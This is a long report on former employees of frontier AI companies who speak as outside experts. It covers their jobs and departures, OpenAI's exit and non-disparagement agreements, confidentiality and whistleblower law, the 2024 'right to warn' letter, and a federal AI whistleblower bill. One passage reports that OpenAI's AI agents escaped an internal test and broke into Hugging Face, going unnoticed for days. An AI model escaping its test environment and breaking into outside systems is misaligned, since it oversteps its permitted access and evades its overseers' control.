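# Former employees of frontier AI companies as outside experts

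## Who left, and how they spoke in public

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since early 2024, a small number of their employees have left and then spoken publicly about them to lawmakers, courts and journalists, and in long essays. In this report, a former employee is anyone who used to work at such a company, whether they resigned or were dismissed. These people have standing as experts because they recently had inside access and no longer answer to the employer that gave it to them, two things that seldom go together. Inside access means being able to see a company's unreleased models, internal results, security or decisions.

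Much of what they say concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several of the companies openly aim to build. Definitions vary, but William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who spoke at the same hearing, wrote that people in policy circles often take AGI for science fiction or a marketing ploy, while many of the scientists and engineers working on it think it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

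### What the companies know and governments do not

A company works with a new model before the public can use it, and often before the public has heard of it. In September 2026 OpenAI chose to tell reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release. It did so during a press briefing about a mathematical result, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

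Outsiders mostly learn about test results through documents the company has written. OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major launch, and David Robinson led the writing of those reports until the autumn of 2026, as he explained in an essay that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length. Someone in that job has normally seen the results themselves, which a legislator knows only from the report.

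Security is even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously, but Saunders testified to a weakness that readers could not have discovered from any published report. For long periods, he said, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

Former employees can also speak about how a company decides that a model is ready for release. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks. An outsider might learn that the board existed, but whether it ever stopped anything is something people learn by working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, told the New York Times that the company's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down, in a June 2024 report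 that the NZ Herald also carried.

The companies do not know everything about their own systems either. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo later told the New York City Council that OpenAI took days to find out. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Kokotajlo was drawing on OpenAI's own disclosure. So governments know less about AI systems than the companies do, but the companies also have gaps in their knowledge that no former employee can fill.

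To regulate AI, a government has to decide which tests to require and what counts as a failure, so it needs to know what the companies already test and what they find. Toner argued that without independent audits, lawmakers have to rely on the companies' own account of what they are doing and why it is safe. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), likewise complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories wrote that as long as there was no effective government oversight, current and former employees like themselves were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. This implies that former employees matter less as audits and reporting duties improve. Toner proposed both transparency requirements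 for developers, which she expected to shrink the information gap between companies and government, and licensed auditors, to whom companies could show confidential material without publishing it.

### Contracts, equity and current staff

Current employees have more recent knowledge than former ones, but contracts and incentives make it hard for them to share it. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing the employer's non-public information and normally continues after the job ends. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the employer, even when the criticism is true and based on public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to accept a non-disparagement agreement as part of a general release, a document in which they gave up legal claims against the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share in the company's value that they had already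 earned.

Vesting rules for equity differ by company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, said that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests. He left after four months and forfeited his Anthropic equity, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Current employees also risk retaliation for speaking up, such as dismissal or loss of equity. All four people who signed the 2024 letter as current OpenAI employees did so anonymously. By 2026 some current employees had become bolder. When Coxon resigned with a public warning, two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed parts of it under their own names. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter that July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The public can therefore now hear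 the general warning without anyone having to resign. But confidentiality agreements cover details about particular models or incidents, and they bind former employees too.

### The people

The table lists the main former employees in the order in which they left, as far as the public record allows.

| Person | Employer | Job | Left | Resigned or dismissed | First notable public act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
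| William Saunders | OpenAI | Technical staff, alignment research | 15 February 2024 | Resigned | Statement on the web forum LessWrong, spring 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Policy staff, governance research | April 2024 | Resigned | Statement on LessWrong, spring 2024 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Safety researcher | By mid-May 2024 | Dismissed | *Situational Awareness*, a forecast in essays, June 2024 |
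| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | Technical staff | By 4 June 2024 | Not stated | "Right to warn" letter, 4 June 2024 |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Technical staff | By 4 June 2024 | Not stated | The same letter |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | Technical staff | By 4 June 2024 | Not stated | The same letter |
| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind | Technical staff | By 4 June 2024 | Not stated | The same letter |
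| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Policy staff, head of a policy team | Announced 23 October 2024 | Resigned | Resignation essay, October 2024 |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Announced January 2025 | Resigned | Post on X, January 2025 |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Research scientist | 9 June 2026 | Resigned | Resignation essay, 15 July 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | Announced 8 September 2026 | Resigned | Post on X, the same day |
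| David Robinson | OpenAI | Head of safety transparency | Week ending 3 October 2026 | Resigned | Essay in *The Atlantic*, 3 October 2026 |

Some of these departure dates are more certain than others. Saunders gave his own on LessWrong, where he posts as William S, and Turner gives the exact day in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Kokotajlo's is known to the month, as Fortune (2024) reports that he joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. The four people marked "by 4 June 2024" signed the letter of that date as former employees but didn't say when they had left. The dates for Brundage and Adler are when their departures were announced, which may not have been their last days of work. Meyer (2024) reported Brundage's exit in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, and Nolan (2025) reported Adler's. Accounts of Coxon's announcement differ by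 a day. One Fortune article gives Monday, but Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* both give Tuesday, 8 September.

Of the eight people whose manner of leaving is in the table, only Aschenbrenner lost his job against his will. Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI "reportedly fired" him "for leaking information".

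Ten of the twelve had worked at OpenAI, so what the public learns about frontier AI companies from former employees is mostly about OpenAI and may not apply to the others. The twelve are also people who chose to talk. By Kokotajlo's count, the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, and few of those who left have said much in public. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, had still not publicly criticised its approach to safety when Nolan wrote in January 2025. Outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a former employee is content, cautious or bound by a contract.

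### What each job lets a person see

Newspapers tend to call all of these people "researchers" or "insiders", which hides differences in their former jobs that matter for judging what they say. When Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a joint letter in August 2024 supporting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, Saunders signed as a former "Member of Technical Staff" and Kokotajlo as a former "Member of Policy Staff" (Saunders and Kokotajlo 2024).

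Technical staff build, train and test the models. William S says he worked on getting language models to spot mistakes in other language models, and later managed a team of four that tried to understand what goes on inside them. Someone with that job can speak from experience about access controls or how well anyone understands a model's behaviour. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Drawing on his own daily work, he told the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

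Former employees sometimes know little more about a company's decisions than a well-connected journalist might. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon, and sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed terms. He learned from a group chat that Google had signed, and by his account the company never announced the deal internally.

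Policy staff are closer to a company's decisions than technical staff but work less directly with its systems. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting AI progress. Brundage led a team that thought about policies to help both the company and society at large. Robinson falls somewhere between technical and policy staff. He was on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. According to a report in Hebrew, Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he also led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages dangerous capabilities. People in such jobs can say what the rules were and whether colleagues followed them. If asked whether an engineer could have copied GPT-4, they would usually be passing on what an engineer had told them.

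Board members see a company differently from its employees. They can dismiss the chief executive, but they depend on executives for much of what they know. Helen Toner never worked for OpenAI. She sat on the nonprofit board that governs it from 2021 until November 2023, while working at a Georgetown University research centre. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it was concerned about his candour, but he returned a few days later. Toner's testimony reflected her position as a board member. She told the senators that a company's internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line", and did not describe any model or test that the public had not seen.

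The hearing at which she and Saunders spoke was subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". The witness list on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page also includes Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist, and David Evan Harris. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reports that Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Of the four witnesses, only Saunders had been on OpenAI's staff.

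### The routes they took

Journalists often call these people whistleblowers. A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, and the law protects only some of these disclosures. The word fits some of the twelve better than others. An Axios headline called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He warned instead about where the pressure to race would lead.

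In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment. Testimony followed, at first from volunteers. In October 2026 the New York City Council also used a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to bring in Kokotajlo and Turner, while Coxon came voluntarily. Some also wrote forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards AGI that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released in April 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Such forecasts often rely on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. A group of former OpenAI staff filed an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to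 a lawsuit try to influence its outcome, in Elon Musk's case against the company.

The resignation essay is the most personal way to speak out, and the content of these essays varies a good deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner names the executives he lobbied and recounts his dealings with them one by one, so that they can contradict him. Robinson's essay is about 1,270 words long and mostly about culture. It cites safety failures that the companies had already disclosed, and he opened it by conceding that announcing such a resignation had become "something of a cliché".

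## What the exit agreements forbade, and what confidentiality still covers

Few of OpenAI's former employees criticised it in public before May 2024, perhaps partly because of an exit agreement that hardly anyone outside the company had heard of. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the agreement on 17 May and published parts of the underlying documents five days later. OpenAI dropped the harshest terms within about a week. The ordinary confidentiality agreement that employees sign when they join still applies and is now the main legal limit on what former employees can say.

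### OpenAI's exit process

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", which entitled the holder to a share of future profits and worked much like stock. The agreements granting those units required anyone who left to sign a release of claims or lose their units, including vested ones. Most people would have had little reason to think about this until they resigned.

Departing employees received a termination letter. In one letter, OpenAI gave the person 60 days to sign the release "in order to retain such Units". The release came separately and could have a much shorter deadline. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, and reported that OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer.

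The release also contained the non-disparagement promise. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper, who wrote that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. A former employee who had signed therefore couldn't tell a journalist or a senator why they were declining to comment.

If an employee refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested units, or let them keep the units but stop them from selling. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff couldn't sell on a stock exchange. They had to wait for tender offers, which are occasional sales that a company arranges with outside investors. OpenAI decided who could take part, and Vox reported that the company had reserved the right to exclude former employees.

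Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity, according to Business Insider. Technology workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity and tend to regard vested equity as money already earned.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. The New York Times later put the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, and other accounts rounded it up to nearly $2 million. Before OpenAI changed its policy, he guessed on LessWrong that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is the best evidence that the threat was serious, because he acted as though the money was gone. It also made him one of the few former employees who could tell reporters about the agreement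 without breaking it.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published company incorporation documents from April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and, it reported, gave the company similar powers. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but some former employees did not believe him. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known.

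OpenAI then wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also said it wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement terms, or any non-solicitation terms, which bar people who leave from recruiting the company's staff or customers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from the standard exit papers for future leavers. Kokotajlo had not signed, so he kept his units under these terms. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had also agreed to let former employees sell in tender offers on the same terms as current staff. Otherwise, the company could still have punished critics by excluding them from a sale.

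The release covered all agreements except those in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Employees seldom get such a promise unless they negotiate it, and senior people are in the best position to negotiate. Some of the people who knew most may therefore still be bound not to criticise the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many people the letter reached. Anyone it missed would still have been forbidden by contract to say so. A few people described their own position. Jacob Hilton, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity, and that the company had now released him. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy there, wrote that he had no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI. Such statements are useful, but they were voluntary and can't show how many others remained under the old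 terms.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US investment markets, about OpenAI's agreements. Piper had shown that the exit papers kept people from speaking to the public. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts also kept them from speaking to the government, which would have been illegal.

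According to the Post, they said that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award. When a whistleblower's information leads to large penalties, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects, so an employee who has signed away that right has less reason to risk reporting.

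OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a policy on an internal website can conflict with the contract an employee has signed, and a worried employee will probably go by the contract. Still, the complaint is an allegation by people whose names are not public, and the SEC does not normally confirm or deny investigations.

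### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there in mid-2024 that the company had asked at least some employees to sign such terms and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

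McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had once worked at Anthropic, disagreed. He wrote that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. Going by these two accounts, Anthropic had used the same kind of secrecy as OpenAI, but on a smaller scale and without the threat to equity. McCandlish's promise was also narrower than OpenAI's because, as worded, it covered only criticism about safety.

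Google DeepMind's best-known restriction limits where departing staff may work. Press reports in April 2025 described non-compete terms that stopped some of its staff in Britain from joining a rival for six months, or a year for some senior researchers. Google typically kept paying them during that time. The company said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

A non-compete can discourage researchers from talking, though it doesn't forbid them to. A researcher who spends a year on Google's payroll without working has good reason not to antagonize the company, and their knowledge becomes less current in the meantime. California doesn't enforce most non-competes, so people who worked there for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually don't face one.

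### What ended and what remains

Unlike general releases and non-competes, non-disparagement terms and confidentiality agreements limit what a person may say. Non-disparagement terms cover opinions, and confidentiality agreements cover information, whether or not it makes the company look bad.

In 2024 OpenAI largely ended non-disparagement for its former staff, along with the threat to cancel their equity. Anthropic cut back its own terms the same summer. The releases that people had already signed still waived their legal claims, and British non-competes continued. All three companies left their confidentiality agreements unchanged, because a rival would gain a great deal from knowing how OpenAI trains its models, and publishing a security flaw could help a thief. Even strong critics of the exit agreements mostly accepted that the companies could keep trade secrets.

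The difficulty is that the employer decides first what counts as confidential. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the case from twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives to Altman. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The company said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company.

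The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that justified dismissing them. Without an answer, outsiders can't judge who is right, and disappearing messages make it harder for anyone to settle the question. But a current employee who reads about the case will learn that a private conversation with an outside safety researcher can get them fired.

### When the law overrides the contract

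Several US laws let people disclose confidential information even if they have signed agreements not to, but all of these laws have conditions that a worried employee could easily miss.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability under trade-secret law to someone who reveals a trade secret to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The person must do it in confidence, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover publishing the secret in a newspaper. The statute does not expressly mention claims for breach of contract, but a company would have difficulty persuading a judge to punish a report that Congress had chosen to protect.

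SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers' complaint about OpenAI relied on this rule. It protects contact with the SEC, so it doesn't help someone who wants to warn a different agency about a dangerous model, unless the company has also misled its investors.

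California's Labor Code goes further. Employers may not stop employees from giving information to a government agency, or from testifying to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of law. Another California statute bars separation agreements that prevent people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. This protection is unusual because it covers conversations with anyone, including journalists.

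Each of these protections requires a suspected violation of law. That works fairly well for fraud or harassment but badly for AI, because for most of the period since 2024 a company could legally train a model that its own staff thought dangerous. Newer whistleblower laws, such as the one California passed in 2025, cover some of these cases.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in California left OpenAI in early 2024 and signed everything the company gave her. She knows about a flaw that would let a colleague copy an unreleased model, has seen an unpublished test result for that model, and remembers a manager telling her team that the tests must not delay the launch. The table shows roughly what she could have done under each restriction, given the general rules above. The actual answer would depend on the exact wording of what she signed.

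| Restriction | Telling a journalist | Telling a regulator | Telling a legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids the flaw and the test result, and probably the remark | Allows a confidential report of any of the three if it concerns a suspected violation of law | Allows a confidential report on the same condition; she has much less protection at a public hearing unless a subpoena compels her to answer |
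| Non-disparagement | Forbids criticism based on any of the three, even if the facts are already public | Cannot lawfully block a report of a suspected violation | Forbids voluntary criticism, except about unlawful conduct |
| General release | No limit on speech | No limit on speech, though she can no longer sue over her own treatment | No limit on speech |
| Non-compete (void in California) | No limit on speech | No limit on speech | No limit on speech |

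The flaw is the easiest of the three to report. If OpenAI had told investors that its models were secure, she could go to the SEC, and her evidence would be specific enough to check. The test result is harder to report because a poor result doesn't violate the law. Her right to report it depends on whether some law required the company to disclose it or act on it. The manager's remark may not be a trade secret, but many confidentiality agreements also cover internal discussions. The remark would be most useful as evidence of what the company knew when it made a decision.

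OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 would have lifted the restriction in the second row for her. She could then tell a journalist that she thought the company was careless, and she could comment on anything it had published. But she still couldn't describe the flaw, the test or, most likely, the meeting. This helps explain why people often complain that former employees give strong warnings but few details. When the "right to warn" letter appeared in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that the specific charges were thin and named the agreements as one possible explanation.

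### The New York subpoenas

A subpoena can let someone speak where a contract would otherwise make it risky. Courts generally won't enforce a private contract to stop a person from giving evidence that the law compels. Many confidentiality agreements also contain an exception for disclosures that the law requires, often on condition that the employee warns the company first so it can object. A witness who testifies voluntarily can't use that exception, even if he says the same things.

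A California law voids any contract term, agreed since 2019, that waives a person's right to testify about alleged crimes or sexual harassment in an official proceeding. It applies only when the witness has a court order, a subpoena or a written request from an agency or the legislature, so a written invitation is enough in those cases. A witness testifying about other subjects, including most AI risks, has to rely on the general principle, and has a much stronger argument with a subpoena than with an invitation.

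This may be why the New York City Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner in October 2026 but not Coxon. Neither Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, nor Gioino gives a reason for the subpoenas, but Stan adds that Coxon appeared in person and the other two remotely. Turner confirmed beforehand that he planned to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. His looks like what lawyers call a "friendly subpoena", which protects a willing witness. Coxon came at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, and may have judged that he didn't need that protection for what he intended to say.

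The council may also simply have wanted to use its powers. Menin issued her first subpoena that September, to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them.

Kokotajlo and Turner probably got limited protection. Under New York's rules of civil procedure, a body other than a court must ask a judge to order compliance with its subpoena before a person who ignores it can be punished for contempt. SpaceXAI stayed away from the October hearing despite its subpoena, and agreed to appear at a later one after city officials threatened to go to a judge, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. New York subpoenas also don't normally reach people outside the state. If the two men were outside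 New York when they testified by video, they could perhaps have refused without consequences, and a former employer could argue that they had spoken by choice.

Even a fully enforceable subpoena protects only truthful answers to the council's questions. The confidentiality agreement remains in force, so a witness loses that protection if he volunteers an unrelated secret or repeats his testimony with extra details on a podcast the next day. The subpoena made little practical difference to Turner's main story, because he had published his account of Google's internal discussions in July, three months before anyone compelled him to speak.

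Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The confidential option is safer for someone who knows a trade secret and suspects a violation of law, because the federal immunity covers a private report to a local official but not a statement at a public hearing.

Companies can use subpoenas as well. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers served one on Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in the company's lawsuit with Musk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that, according to Johnston, they asked for "every former employee we had spoken to" and what the group had said to them. OpenAI had accused its critics of taking Musk's money, which Johnston denies. At least seven nonprofits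 that had criticised the company received subpoenas. A former employee who had spoken privately to such a group would now have to consider that the company might find out.

### What former employees have left out

Nobody can measure how much these agreements have kept from the public, because outsiders can't tell why a former employee is silent. The best available evidence is what former employees have said about the limits on what they can disclose.

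Kokotajlo was the clearest about the limits on what he could say. In the LessWrong discussion where he estimated his lost equity, he explained that he was still not completely free to speak because he had signed an agreement when he joined OpenAI. Refusing the exit papers, which he expected to cost him a lot of money, had only spared him new obligations. He was still holding some things back, and he didn't say how important they were.

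Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If that is right, his time at OpenAI helped him interpret public facts, but the essays contain no confidential facts from the company, and readers who took them for a leak were mistaken.

Former OpenAI staff criticized the company more often in the months after May 2024, once it had lifted the non-disparagement terms. Some of the criticism was specific, such as William Saunders's testimony about weak access controls, but detailed claims about particular models or test results remained rare. This is indirect evidence that confidentiality restrained former staff more than non-disparagement had, though most of them may have had no such secrets to tell.

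## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the protections that followed

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted frontier AI companies to stop using contracts and the fear of retaliation to keep staff quiet about risk. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of those eleven gave their names (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Ziegler), and all five had left the company. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI.

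The remaining two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left the company, but Neel Nanda was still a researcher there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of a frontier company to sign by name. He said on X that he had nothing in particular to warn about at either company and was supporting the general principle.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They could vouch that the risks were serious but couldn't confirm what was happening inside OpenAI.

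### Dangerous but legal

The signatories, who did not accuse any company of a crime, wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and resigned after concluding that it wouldn't. No statute required AI companies to do a particular amount of safety research, so he had no violation to report.

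US law did protect some warnings about legal but dangerous conduct. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But private-sector workers are mostly protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They name New York as an exception among the states. Its labour law protects current and former employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe endangers the public. The New York law was little help to people employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

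### The four principles

The first principle was the easiest for a company to accept. It committed the company not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested economic benefits. Accepting it would not require a company to reveal secrets, and OpenAI had already given up most of the practice. But OpenAI had kept the agreements that bound both sides, and the principle would have ended those too where they covered risk-related criticism.

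The signatories limited the promise to "risk-related" concerns, which let companies go on forbidding other criticism. People could easily disagree about which concerns are risk-related. A former employee might think a chief executive's honesty matters a great deal to safety, as OpenAI's board apparently did in November 2023, while the company's lawyers might call criticism of it a personal attack.

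The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Presumably they meant that employees should be able to check that the company can't identify them, whereas users of an ordinary company hotline have to trust that it can't. Real anonymity is hard to provide, because if only five people have seen a test result, a report about it narrows the sender down to those five even without a name. The letter also didn't specify who would choose or fund the independent organisation.

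Under the third principle, companies would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff speak to the public, the board, regulators and outside experts. In return, the signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. This was a big concession, because a company could plausibly claim a safety finding as a secret. For example, a result showing that a model can help with a cyberattack would warn the public but also reveal to competitors what the model can do. The letter says only that intellectual property interests should be "appropriately protected", so the employer still decides first what to keep secret.

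Most of the controversy was about the fourth principle, which would stop companies from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public.

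The principle doesn't specify who decides that a process has failed. If a company investigates a danger that an engineer reported and tells her it disagrees, she may think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked. The principle also sets no deadline or minimum level of danger, and it doesn't repeat the exception for trade secrets. It could have applied immediately, because in June 2024 no company had a process that met the signatories' standard.

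Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected on X that safety staff would in effect be free to disclose whatever they judged best, and that leaks from frontier companies can be dangerous. The objection is serious, especially when the confidential information is a security flaw.

However, without something like the fourth principle, a company can ignore every internal warning and still enforce its confidentiality agreements. European law already protects some public disclosures after other channels have failed, although it sets deadlines and conditions that the letter lacked. The idea was therefore less radical than some critics suggested.

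### How the companies responded

OpenAI told reporters that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, announced the week before the letter. VentureBeat noted that the committee included many of OpenAI's board members. Google declined to comment.

The hotline and the committee did not meet the signatories' requests. OpenAI ran the hotline, so employees had to trust the company not to try to identify callers. The committee consisted of directors and company staff, so it was not an independent organisation. OpenAI did later publish its internal policy on raising concerns.

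In October 2024, Anthropic made a more specific promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It said staff would get an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and it ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments met most of the letter's first principle and a small part of the second. As far as the public record shows, no frontier AI company has accepted the fourth.

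### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), also known as S. 1792. Three Democrats and two other Republicans joined him as sponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees, and current and former independent contractors, who report any of the following:

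- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit the security provision almost exactly, because he gave it to a Senate subcommittee.

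The bill would protect whistleblowers even if they turned out to be wrong. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as acting in good faith, but the bill's text is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief. An employee who sincerely believes something absurd could still be denied protection.

The information can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It can also go to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or city councils. If the bill had been law in October 2026, it would probably not have covered what Kokotajlo and Alex Turner told the New York City Council.

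An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could sue in federal court and get a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. She would only need to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. Under the procedure the bill borrows from an aviation safety law, the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without her report.

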